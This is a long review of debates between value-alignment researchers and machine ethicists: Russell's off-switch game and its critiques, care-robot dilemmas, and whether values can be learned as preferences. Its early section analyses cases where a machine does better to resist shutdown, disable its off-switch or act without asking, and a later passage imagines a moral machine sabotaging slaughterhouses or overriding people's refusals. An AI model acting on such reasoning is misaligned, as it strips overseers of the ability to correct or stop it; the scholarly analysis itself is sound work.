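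Russell also worries about dependence. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning what each generation needed to keep civilisation going. If machines can run it for us, the practical reason to go on learning may disappear. He suggests that well-designed machines might insist that people stay in charge, even if "myopic and lazy humans" disagreed. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his proposal, because a machine that protects people's autonomy by refusing their requests needs some way to decide which of their preferences should prevail.

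At the third workshop the group considered how these problems would arise in a digital assistant that could use its owner's credit cards, screen calls and manage money. The assistant would start out ignorant of its owner's preferences and have to learn them, partly from similar users. It would treat a command as evidence of what the owner wants, and weigh the harm a mistake could do against the nuisance of asking. Even with only one owner, it would need to consider other people's preferences too, or it might help its owner by stealing or by constantly pestering people.

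### Criticism of the proof

Russell claims only that CIRL machines benefit people "under certain assumptions". The result for the off-switch game depends on many assumptions. The machine must share the human's objective, maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. The human must know at least as much as the machine about whether the action is good, and must choose correctly. There must be only one decision, asking must carry no penalty, and the human's answer must be the machine's only source of new information. Later researchers have relaxed most of these conditions, and each time they have found cases in which the machine should not defer to the human.

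Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, let the game run for many rounds. ("Corrigibility" means a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The machine proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing for the moment and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave found that they could fix this simply by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "shut down". An order to shut down then means that no other action is worth trying either.

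The burden of asking is harder to remove. In the table above, a machine that is 99% confident gains only 0.1 by deferring, so it will act without asking if the burden on the human is greater than that. Most people would want this in a household robot, which would be useless if it asked before picking up every mug. Freedman and Gleave also noticed that when their machines disobeyed, they typically paused or waited for more information and were unlikely to carry out the plan the human had rejected. They suggested that a machine might be corrigible enough to avoid disaster without being perfectly corrigible. Their evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a few toy examples.

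Russell himself helped to show what happens when the machine knows things the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, give the example of an assistant that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern kind. The four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, the payoffs are:

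| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even though the user is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing, the best policy has the assistant sometimes act without asking her.

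If the assistant could tell her everything it knew, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the machine defer less often, although it never lowers the best payoff they can achieve together. This counts against the hope that a beneficial machine will always leave people in control. It doesn't count against the claim that such machines are beneficial, because the user in the example is better off when the assistant does not always ask. The conflict matters most for very capable machines, which are likely to know much that people do not.

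Neth (2025) raises a more philosophical objection in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The original proof resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which states that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth argues that this holds only for certain decision-makers. Designers might want a machine that gives special weight to the worst case, and such a machine can have good reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Good's theorem also requires the machine to be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is too hard to compute in general, so a real machine would have to approximate it. If the machine allows for its own errors, it may sometimes do better to refuse free information.

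Neth also argues that asking can be worse than acting when the answer might be misleading. A digital assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The assistant might mishear her answer, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

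The arithmetic adds little to the 2016 paper, which already allowed for human error, but Neth draws a more damaging conclusion from it. Whether the machine defers now depends on its starting beliefs, particularly how sure it was about the hotel. Russell recommended uncertainty because nobody can reliably write down the right objective, but writing down the right starting beliefs is probably just as hard. Neth therefore thinks anyone who wants a proof must choose between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real machines, and weak ones, which apply widely but guarantee little.

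One reply is that failures to defer would be rare. Neth answers that a single irreversible mistake could be catastrophic, and that people give misleading signals about their preferences all the time. Both points are fair, but they count more against a guarantee than against the approach. Neth accepts that teaching machines as we go may still be better than giving them a fixed objective.

The longest-running dispute is about machines that have learned the wrong thing. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the reward model removes the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on one small, verified piece of software, so that it could survive mistakes elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, known as "fully updated deference", is that a machine would do better to resist being switched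 off, study people until it has nothing more to learn from them, and then act on its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2016, when they wrote that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

Russell and Yudkowsky argued the point in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay that includes their replies to each other. Russell answered that a machine could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given zero probability to what people really want, which they should never do. He added that if the machine's final view of human preferences was only slightly wrong, people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops listening once it expects no more useful evidence, which happens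 long before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule people can now write to end up far from human values. The essay concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a machine could acquire a wrong picture of human preferences that nobody could correct. Carey's examples show that this is possible in principle, but neither Russell nor Yudkowsky showed how likely it is.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to the AI systems developers actually build. Neth observes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that in practice AI agents usually treat their goals as settled, in which case they would lack the uncertainty that makes Russell's machine defer. The paper also acknowledges a rival view, which it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, that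 rewarding deference in training could make it a stable habit. If so, machines might let people switch them off even without the uncertainty on which the off-switch game depends.

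## The machine ethics position: machines that reason about right and wrong

Russell's design does not require a machine to know right from wrong, and many machine ethicists doubted that a machine without that knowledge would be reliably safe. A machine whose goals match ours in familiar situations may go wrong in an unfamiliar one, and if its reasoning is amoral, it cannot detect the error.

### What designers cannot foresee

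The philosopher James Moor worked out in 2006 what a capacity for moral reasoning would add to an ordinary machine. As Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, explained again a year later, there are at least four kinds of ethical agent:

- An *ethical impact agent* does good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduce the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
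- An *implicit ethical agent* has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the customer's balance and limits withdrawals.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out what matters ethically in a range of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as normal adults do.

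Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents. He thought full agents might never exist and implicit ones would not be enough as robots became more autonomous. He acknowledged that the difference between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes only a matter of degree.

In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) similarly aimed to design machines that act *as if* they were moral agents. This let them put off the question of whether a computer can have a mind, on which they disagreed.

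Many machines need only operational morality, which is enough wherever designers can foresee every situation. Allen, Smit and Wallach explained in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) why designers often cannot. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to one machine, and different companies build its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole machine will respond to a new situation.

Allen had a mild version of the problem when he drove from Texas to California. He did not try to use one of his credit cards until he was near the Pacific. The card company's computer found no earlier purchases across the country, flagged the transaction as suspicious and refused to pay for his petrol. He telephoned the company, and an employee heard his explanation and cleared the account. Allen and his co-authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving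 operation. The question is fair, but a person solved Allen's problem, so the story supports human oversight at least as well as it supports moral machines.

They also argued that ordinary product safety would not be enough. A complicated machine that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that does not protect the people it hurts. To minimise harm, a machine has to recognise the harmful consequences of its options and choose accordingly. *Moral Machines* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) described the software of the time as "ethically blind" because it made decisions without moral reasoning.

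This argument requires a machine that can do more than predict harm well, because harm is often only one of the things at stake. A patient who refuses medicine may come to harm without it, but it would still be wrong for a robot to force the patient to take it.

### The care robot and its battery

Vallor gives the example of a robot that looks after an elderly or housebound person. Its battery is low when medicine is due, so it must either deliver the medicine on schedule or stop to recharge. The right choice could depend on how badly the person needs the medicine and what might happen if the robot delays recharging. If the designers knew these things in advance, they could program the answer, and operational morality would be enough. But in a real home, prescriptions change, patients get worse and batteries wear out.

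A top-down approach begins with explicit rules or an ethical theory. One version uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to derive what a robot must, may and must not do. Selmer Bringsjord, who attended the workshops, has developed such logics for robots. He and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu argued in 2015 that ethical rules belong in a robot's operating system, the layer on which all its other software depends. Such a robot is attractive because engineers can check every step of its reasoning.

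Suppose the care robot must deliver medicine at eight o'clock and must recharge whenever its battery falls below 10%. At eight the battery is at 9%. The robot cannot do both, so its duty to recharge implies a duty not to deliver the medicine. It is now obliged both to deliver the medicine and not to deliver it, which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove that the robot ought to throw the medicine away.

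The designers can prevent this by ranking the rules. But a robot that always puts recharging first may sit on its charger while someone needs insulin, and one that always puts medicine first may run out of power on the stairs while carrying a vitamin pill. The designers can add exceptions for insulin and vitamins, but they will then need more for the cases they overlooked.

Vallor thinks all rule-based ethics has this trouble. Kant prohibited lying, yet most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding. If the rule has exceptions, nobody can list them all beforehand. If it always holds but can conflict with other duties, no universal rule settles which duty comes first. A machine with only rules will therefore be brittle. It may make a terrible mistake because it is too rigid, do nothing, or resolve the conflict more or less arbitrarily. Bringsjord and his colleagues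 later worked on logics that take account of context, which should help, but somebody still has to specify which features of the context matter.

Utilitarianism avoids conflicts between rules by having only one, to do whatever has the best consequences overall. The care robot would compare the likely harm of a late dose with the likely harm of a flat battery. However, Wallach (2009) points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that a computer would need to know a great deal about the world, human psychology and the effects of its actions to make such calculations. Consequences also go on indefinitely, so the designers would have to decide where the robot should stop counting them.

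Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson use a more flexible top-down method. They treat duties as "prima facie", meaning that each one counts but others can outweigh it. They derive the principle for weighing duties from particular cases on which ethicists agree. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried this in a simulated robot and a real one, and argued that such principles can also justify the robot's actions.

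Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, had already worked through a case very like Vallor's, except that their robot reminds the patient to take the medicine instead of bringing it. The robot scores six possible actions on seven duties. In this case every action scores 0 on three of them, including the duty to minimise harm to the patient. The table shows the scores on the other four, with a total added.

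| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind the patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify someone else | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

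Adding up the scores would leave three actions tied, but the robot's principle selects the reminder. Reminding scores two points more than recharging on commitments and two points less on readiness, and the two actions score the same on everything else. The principle must therefore give more weight to keeping a commitment than to readiness, at least when the scores are like these. The robot gives the reminder even though it predicts no harm from a delay. If the patient urgently needed the medicine, recharging would presumably lose points for harm as well.

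People can examine and dispute a table like this, which is a merit. But somebody has to choose the seven duties and decide how each fact about the patient changes the scores, and much of the moral judgement goes into those decisions. A principle drawn from cases on which ethicists agree may also be a poor guide to cases on which they disagree.

### Learning, and learning within limits

In a bottom-up approach, the robot tries different actions and learns from the rewards it receives for morally praiseworthy ones. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might acquire intelligence through an education like a child's, and the same could apply to morals. A care robot might practise on thousands of simulated deliveries while nurses judged its choices. It could then learn distinctions nobody had thought to program, such as which patients become anxious when a dose is ten minutes late.

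The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy defended something like this in an online exchange with Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011). Dancy thought it was a mistake to ask for machines that follow moral principles, because people do not behave well by following principles either. Juries, for example, can tell whether someone was negligent even though there are no general criteria for negligence. He suggested that neural networks might learn from past cases much as children do, and that engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another, which is impossible with people.

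Allen agreed with much of this. He regarded principles such as maximising welfare as rules of thumb that identify what may matter in a given case, and he accepted that no higher principle settles conflicts between them. Their views were closer than they first appeared, and neither expected a robot to decide what to do simply by applying a finished moral theory.

The obvious weakness of learning is that the results depend on the teacher. Allen and colleagues observed that childhood does not very reliably produce moral adults, so there is reason to doubt that a similar process would reliably produce moral machines. Engineers who copy a machine's skill can also copy its mistakes. Nurses do not need to recharge, so their behaviour would give the care robot few examples of when to do so. It would have to learn that from simulation, or by making mistakes with real patients. Designers also still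 have to choose what to reward, however good the learning algorithm is.

A hybrid approach sets fixed limits and lets the machine learn within them. The care robot might be forbidden to delay a medicine that a doctor has marked as urgent or to let its battery fall too low to call for help. Otherwise it would learn from experience when to deliver first and when to recharge. Vallor expects hybrids to work best because learning makes the machine less brittle and the rules prevent some of the worst mistakes.

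The firm rules can still conflict. If an urgent dose is due when the battery has just reached its minimum, the robot has the same problem as one that runs on logic alone, though this should happen less often. The designers must also decide which matters are too important to leave to learning, and outsiders may find the learned part hard to inspect.

Wallach doubted that rules and learning would be enough, even in combination. He thought machines would also need what he called "supra-rational" faculties, such as emotional intelligence, social skill and an understanding that other people have minds of their own. When a patient refuses a pill, a care robot might have to read the patient's face to tell whether they are in pain, confused or simply determined not to take it.

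Whatever the method, people would need a way to test the machine's judgement. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had suggested a "Moral Turing Test", in which an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, each with one action by a person and one by a machine. The machine fails if the interrogator can identify it more often than chance. They saw that this might set too low a standard, since people often behave badly. Moor preferred to ask the machine to justify its decisions and to judge the justifications, one area of competence at a time. That seems a better test, but only if the reasons the machine gives are the ones that produced its decision.

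### Artificial virtue

Some machine ethicists have drawn on Aristotle's account of how people become good. In his account, people start with simple rules such as "don't lie", imitate those of good character, and through practice acquire *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. John Sullins, a philosopher who took part in the workshops, proposed "artificial phronesis" for social robots in 2016. Vallor describes this as a hybrid in which rules, habits and good examples would gradually produce a more adaptable and creative moral intelligence.

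A good nurse in the care robot's position would probably look for a third option. She might ring the doctor to ask whether the pill can wait, or tell the patient that she will be twenty minutes late. Vallor makes the general point that people facing moral conflicts can talk and negotiate with each other as well as rely on their internal rules.

Vallor called the prospect of artificial practical wisdom "purely hypothetical" in 2018. Such wisdom might require artificial emotions to help a machine tell which of countless facts are relevant, a difficulty known as the frame problem. If those emotions included suffering, it might be wrong to build the machine.

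*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) proposed a more practical route, imitation learning from moral exemplars, and presented it as a solution to value alignment. Someone still has to choose the exemplars, and choosing them well takes some of the wisdom the machine is supposed to acquire. Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has noted that several writers have recommended virtue ethics for machines, but hardly anyone has tried to implement it.

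Wallach and Vallor (2020), in *Moral Machines: From Value Alignment to Embodied Virtue*, make a much bolder claim for virtue than Vallor's workshop essay, which had offered it as one possible kind of hybrid. The chapter begins with the same sentence as the essay and repeats its complaint that utility functions and preference optimisers have no ethical significance in themselves. Wallach and Vallor then argue that people can be assured of the safety of human-level and superintelligent AI *only* if it embodies something like virtue or moral character, and conclude that virtue is a more appropriate long-term goal for AI safety research than value alignment.

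The idea is attractive because a person of good character can usually be trusted in situations for which nobody has written a rule, and a superintelligent machine would meet many such situations. But to justify the claim that only good character would make such machines safe, Wallach and Vallor would have to rule out every other method, including strict limits on what the machines can do. Human character may also be a less dependable model than it appears, since some psychological experiments suggest that irrelevant details of a situation strongly influence how people behave.

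### Whether anyone should build moral machines

Other critics think that nobody should build moral machines. At least one of them, Deborah Johnson, was at the workshops. She and Keith Miller had argued in 2008 that designers should ensure that responsibility for what machines do stays "tethered to humans". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has also argued that robots should remain tools, for which their owners are responsible.

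Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) made a broader attack in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They cited the money that Elon Musk and others were putting into moral machines as one reason to examine the case for building such machines more closely. They counted six arguments in favor but discussed seven, and rejected them all.

"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" denies that moral machines are inevitable. A machine can work where lives are at stake without making moral decisions. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who remains in charge. A therapy dog in a nursing home needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

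They also don't think that preventing harm requires moral machines. Guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors prevent harm without any moral reasoning. If machine ethicists only want safe robots, they should call them safe, because calling them "moral" encourages people to believe that the robots care about them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins have a similar answer to the argument that complex robots are too unpredictable to program in advance. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, but this did no harm because it could only play Go. They also find it inconsistent to claim both that moral machines are necessary because robots are unpredictable and that the public will trust these machines.

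Some machine ethicists hope that moral robots would refuse to let people misuse them, or would reason better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what a good robot should do when an elderly man wants a fourth glass of wine, since bringing it may harm his health and refusing limits his freedom. They add that, without an agreed standard of moral truth, nobody can show that a machine reasons better about morality. Even if a machine did reason better, they argue, citing Vallor, people who left their moral decisions to it might lose the skill of making them. Some also hope to learn about human morality by building moral machines, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason.

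They presumably would not be much impressed by the care robot, since its designers could give it a bigger battery, schedule its charging between doses and have it call a nurse if anything went wrong. This advice is sensible and makes the dilemma look rather contrived. But their answer about unpredictability works less well for a robot like this. AlphaGo's designers could confine it to a board, whereas a robot that shares a home with a sick person will meet all sorts of situations, including some where the nurse does not answer.

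Society could decide not to use such robots without supervision. Allen and colleagues accepted in 2006 that if moral machines proved too hard to develop or manage, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more. But they expected autonomous systems to arrive whether people liked it or not. Such predictions deserve some caution. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, supported a similar prediction by citing a South Korean plan to put a robot in every home by 2010, a goal that was not met.

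Moor had already answered some of these objections. On responsibility, he wrote that a robot without full moral agency would have no rights, so people could treat it as the cause of a harm and repair it. This does not establish who should answer to the patient. He was more persuasive about freedom. A robot might be fully competent to choose a woman's dinner, but she could still reasonably insist on choosing it herself, so competence does not settle where people should use moral machines. He thought the best case for using them was in work that people do badly, such as distributing aid after Hurricane Katrina.

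Several philosophers published replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Some argued that, all things considered, there are strong reasons to keep developing moral machines responsibly. Another reply, based on Aristotle, accepted that such machines may be unnecessary but looked for a deeper reason why in the difference between making things and acting well.

Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. In 2011 Allen told Dancy that he would need a much more detailed account of the risks before he gave up on machines with limited moral abilities. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put the burden on machine ethicists and wanted a moratorium, lasting until that burden was met, on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. One published reply opposed the moratorium and argued for a presumption in favour of letting companies sell these robots. The moratorium would not have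 stopped Bringsjord, Sullins or the Andersons from continuing their research, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted academics to keep studying the issues while it protected the public.

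## Whether human values can be learned as preferences

Machine ethicists and value alignment researchers both wanted machines that treat people well, but they disagreed about what a machine would have to learn to do that. The fullest account of the dispute is Shannon Vallor's essay in Wallach's final report. She does not record who made which argument, so her two sides are composites. She also gives the ethicists much more space, with most of the value alignment researchers' replies taking only a sentence or two. Russell's essay in the same volume partly offsets this imbalance.

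### Preferences and what people ought to do

Both sides used similar cautionary tales, which illustrate that any goal designers can write down leaves out most of what they care about. Vallor imagines a robot barista that learns to serve coffee faster and faster, until it discovers that the fastest way is to throw it in customers' faces. Russell told the Carnegie Council audience about a machine ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible, which might give everyone on Earth tumours so that it could run more trials at once. A person given the same orders would already know that this was out of the question.

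Russell wanted machines to learn the rest by treating people's behaviour as evidence of their preferences. Vallor writes that many supporters of value alignment regard this as a practical version of utilitarianism, in which the machine works out what people want and gives them as much of it as it can. The ethicists objected that what people want is different from what is right. After a talk at Westminster Abbey in late 2018, a canon told Russell that utilitarianism was "complete crap" because ethics must also consider rights and virtues. Russell said that ethicists at the workshops had made the same point in less colourful language. He thought most AI researchers would simply add up everyone's preferences, if they considered the question at all.

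Vallor's example is the conflict between safety and freedom. We could protect a man from nearly every accident by locking him in a padded room, but we may not do it against his will. Yet the law makes him wear a seat belt even if he objects. Vallor says that no fixed rule settles whether freedom or safety should come first in all such cases. People still decide them and can defend their decisions. A seat belt barely restricts the driver, whereas the padded room takes away most of what makes safety worth having. The ethicists concluded that a machine would need to understand freedom and dignity as moral ideas. Neither the preferences people express now nor their past choices reliably show what they ought to do.

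Value alignment researchers answered that these were exactly the cases they were working on. A machine that locked people up for their own safety would have misread what people want, and the purpose of learning preferences is to prevent such mistakes. This answer works well for the padded room, because almost anyone would try to get out, and a machine that learned from behaviour would have plenty of evidence that people hate confinement.

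Russell wanted machines to allow for human error, but to do that they must be able to tell an error from an unusual preference. A driver who never wears a seat belt may care more about comfort than about a small gain in safety, or he may badly want to live and underestimate the danger. If he prefers comfort, a machine that serves his preferences should leave him alone, but if he has misjudged the risk, it should probably remind him. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so the machine can't tell from that alone which explanation is right.

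*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this problem is worse than it looks. AI researchers commonly assume that the probability of a person choosing an option is proportional to e^(β*U*), where *U* is the value the person can expect from the option and β measures how reliably they choose what they value. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the best option.

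Suppose a woman wears her seat belt on 88% of her journeys. There are at least two ways to explain this:

- β is 1, and wearing the belt is worth 2 units more to her than not wearing it.
- β is −1, which means that she tends to choose what she likes least, and wearing the belt is worth 2 units less to her.

The minus signs cancel, so both explanations predict exactly 88%, and watching more journeys would not help the machine choose between them. The second explanation is absurd, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler explanations does not rule out such absurdities. The machine therefore has to start with some assumption about how people make mistakes.

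Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make fairly sensible use of limited time and brainpower. A choice someone has thought about for longer is then better evidence of what they value. This assumption seems reasonable, but it is partly a judgement about what good thinking is, and the designers have to make it before the machine learns anything. The ethicists were therefore right that behaviour alone does not reveal values, but that doesn't mean the missing assumptions must be about justice or dignity.

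### Behaviour without reasons

The ethicists' second argument was that inverse reinforcement learning relies on what people do, and people do many things that are dangerous or wrong. Vallor thought a machine trained this way would have to learn from a narrow, carefully controlled set of examples, which is a serious restriction on a method meant to learn from ordinary life.

Russell's design is a partial answer, because his machine does not copy the people it observes. If it sees a burglary, it learns that the burglar wants money and that the householder wants to keep her things. It still has to decide how much the burglar's wishes should count, which it cannot learn from more observation.

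Even perfect examples would show only what good people do, not why. Vallor bases this objection on Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. She argues that good people do an action because it is right, and that their doing it is not what makes it right. A machine that learns only the pattern of good behaviour misses whatever justifies it. Vallor thinks such a machine could not explain its moral intentions, answer for the results, negotiate when values conflict or learn from its moral mistakes.

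Value alignment researchers could accept the point about justification and still think that behaviour is good evidence. Someone can learn which mushrooms are safe by watching an expert pick them, even though the expert's choice doesn't make them safe. But in another forest, where different mushrooms grow, a learner who knows why the expert rejected some mushrooms will do better than one who only remembers which ones the expert picked.

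For this argument, Vallor draws on Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, who in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) criticised the turn to inverse reinforcement learning as a way to guarantee ethical AI. They argued that people and machines cannot reason together about morals, or even manage basic social coordination, unless the machine can represent norms explicitly. They therefore favoured a hybrid of rules and learning.

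A care robot that has learned from watching nurses to stay out of the bathroom when the door is shut might wait outside after its patient falls in there. If the robot has an explicit privacy norm, the patient's daughter can find out why it waited and tell it to go in when it hears a fall. With only a learned pattern, she has to demonstrate what she wants, perhaps several times, and she can't be sure what the robot has learned.

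Kasenberg and others pointed out a related difficulty in 2018. The usual kind of reward function scores each moment based only on the state of the world at that moment, then adds up the scores. Suppose two robots are standing in identical kitchens at six o'clock, but one has promised to be upstairs by then. The reward function can score them differently only if its description of the present includes the promise. Designers can easily add promises to the description, but first they have to realise that promises matter.

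### Alice and Bob

In his essay for Wallach's report, Russell denies that a machine's reasons have any moral importance of their own. He imagines that Alice and Bob each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless person with two young children. Alice gives without thinking. Bob is moved by Connie's situation and considers alternatives, such as giving the money to a local shelter, before deciding to give it to her. Russell accepts that Bob's response may have some value that Alice's lacks.

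He finds this much harder to believe, however, if Alice and Bob are machines with no experiences. People build machines to bring about consequences, and he thinks that how a machine reaches its decision makes no moral difference if the consequences are identical. A virtuous machine would be useless if its actions turned out very badly for humanity.

Russell is persuasive about what gives a machine its value, but designers also need to predict what it will do. Suppose that the next day Connie has collapsed on the pavement. Alice puts a dollar beside her and walks on, while Bob calls an ambulance. Nobody who had seen only the first day could have predicted the difference. Russell's argument assumes identical consequences, which for a deployed machine would have to include consequences in situations where nobody has tested it. Designers therefore have good reason to care how it makes decisions,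 even if its reasoning has no moral worth.

This does not prove that the machine needs moral concepts. Russell's machine would not act like Alice, because it would try to work out what Connie wants, and someone who has collapsed probably wants an ambulance. Bob, as Russell describes him, also mostly compares consequences.

The case would be harder if Connie were conscious and begged Bob not to call anyone because she was afraid of losing her children. A machine that learns preferences could estimate what Connie and the children want and look for the best overall result. An ethicist would also ask whether Connie has a right to refuse help. If she does, her refusal limits what other people may do to her, however strongly they prefer otherwise. A machine could learn that people usually respect such refusals and still not treat them as rights. It might then override a refusal when most of the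 people involved wanted it to.

### Moral judgement that might diverge

Bob also has a disadvantage, because a machine that thinks before it acts may reach a terrible conclusion, whereas Alice's reflex is at least predictable. According to Vallor, value alignment researchers could object that giving machines their own moral intelligence is both unnecessary and dangerous. It would be unnecessary if machines could learn to behave well by observation, which was in dispute. The danger was that a machine able to reason about ethics would be free to revise its ethics, and might drift away from human morality and interests.

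Vallor records no direct reply. The closest she comes is remarking that many machine ethicists think engineered moral intelligence may be the only reliable way to make AI safe. Their best answer is probably that a machine without moral judgement can diverge too. The barista had no ethical theory to revise, and it still scalded the customers. A machine with a faulty reward function would keep getting high scores, whereas one with some grasp of why people should not get hurt might notice the mistake, and people could argue with it about borderline cases.

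This is a good reason to prefer moral judgement in a machine whose arguments people can follow. It is less reassuring if the machine reasons much better than they do, because they might be unable to tell a moral discovery from a clever error. Suppose such a machine became convinced that farming animals was a grave wrong and began to sabotage slaughterhouses. Some people would call this a malfunction, and others would find some merit in its reasoning. Agreement with prevailing opinion is not a safe test either, because a machine that faithfully learned the preferences of slave owners would have helped to preserve slavery. The ethicists could reduce the danger by limiting how far the machine may act on its own conclusions, but then its safety would no longer depend on moral judgement alone.

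### The exchange Vallor proposed

Vallor found that both groups were deeply committed to keeping people safe and to making AI increase human welfare, which she thought was more than enough common ground for collaboration. She saw no intrinsic conflict between the two research programmes, provided both had enough money and talent, though she admitted this would be hard to achieve in practice.

Learning methods from value alignment could make the ethicists' rule-based systems less brittle, and ethicists could help AI researchers write reward functions that took better account of context and social norms. Vallor also wanted the two groups to jointly warn policymakers and companies against automating safety-critical systems too early. The project recommended that foundations and governments fund as many approaches as possible, in the hope that some would work.

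Safe AI was an easy goal to agree on. Learning could make rules less brittle without requiring anyone to give up a principle, and many machine ethicists already favoured combining rules with learning. The request that ethicists improve reward functions in return was harder to accept, because many of them thought reward functions were the wrong form for moral values. It also fitted poorly with Russell's view that nobody, presumably including philosophers, can reliably write down the right objective.

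### Preferences as evidence of values

Six years later Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues took up many of the ethicists' objections from within AI research. One of the colleagues, Micah Carroll, was at Berkeley, like Russell. Their paper is a wide-ranging review with no new experiments, and they do not claim a decisive argument for any single thesis. It is useful because it connects the philosophical objections to particular assumptions in the mathematics.

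Some argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. A preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. If a man chooses a comedy over a long war film, he may want to laugh, or he may want to go to bed early. Without information about his reason, a machine has no basis for suggesting what he should watch next.

They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options by each value that matters, then tries to weigh the values against each other, and finally chooses. The second stage can fail, as in their example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better, yet they are not equally good. If they were, adding $100 a year to one option would make it better than the other,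 and it obviously would not.

A utility function gives each option one number, so either one option scores higher or the two tie. Neither result describes her position. A machine using these numbers might steer her towards the higher-scoring option before she had made up her mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer it to help her make an informed choice without treating either option as the best.

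This supports the ethicists' complaint that one scale cannot hold all human values, but not the stronger claim that mathematics is no use for representing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several formal methods that allow for such gaps, including separate scores for separate values and ranges in place of single numbers. They also recommend further work on deontic logic, a favourite tool of the machine ethicists. They think ordinary reward functions are fine for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against price.

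They also give a different account of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and say which is better. The developers train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the first so that its answers score well. The people making the comparisons are usually judging which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, as the developers ask them to, rather than saying what they want for themselves. The method therefore supports Russell's side less than its usual name among engineers, "learning human preferences", suggests.

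The distinction can change the result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but this does not tell the developers whether providing one would be right, all things considered. Ratings can also mislead when raters share a blind spot. If most raters miss a form of discrimination, the model will learn to overlook it too. This is a new form of the ethicists' worry about bad examples.

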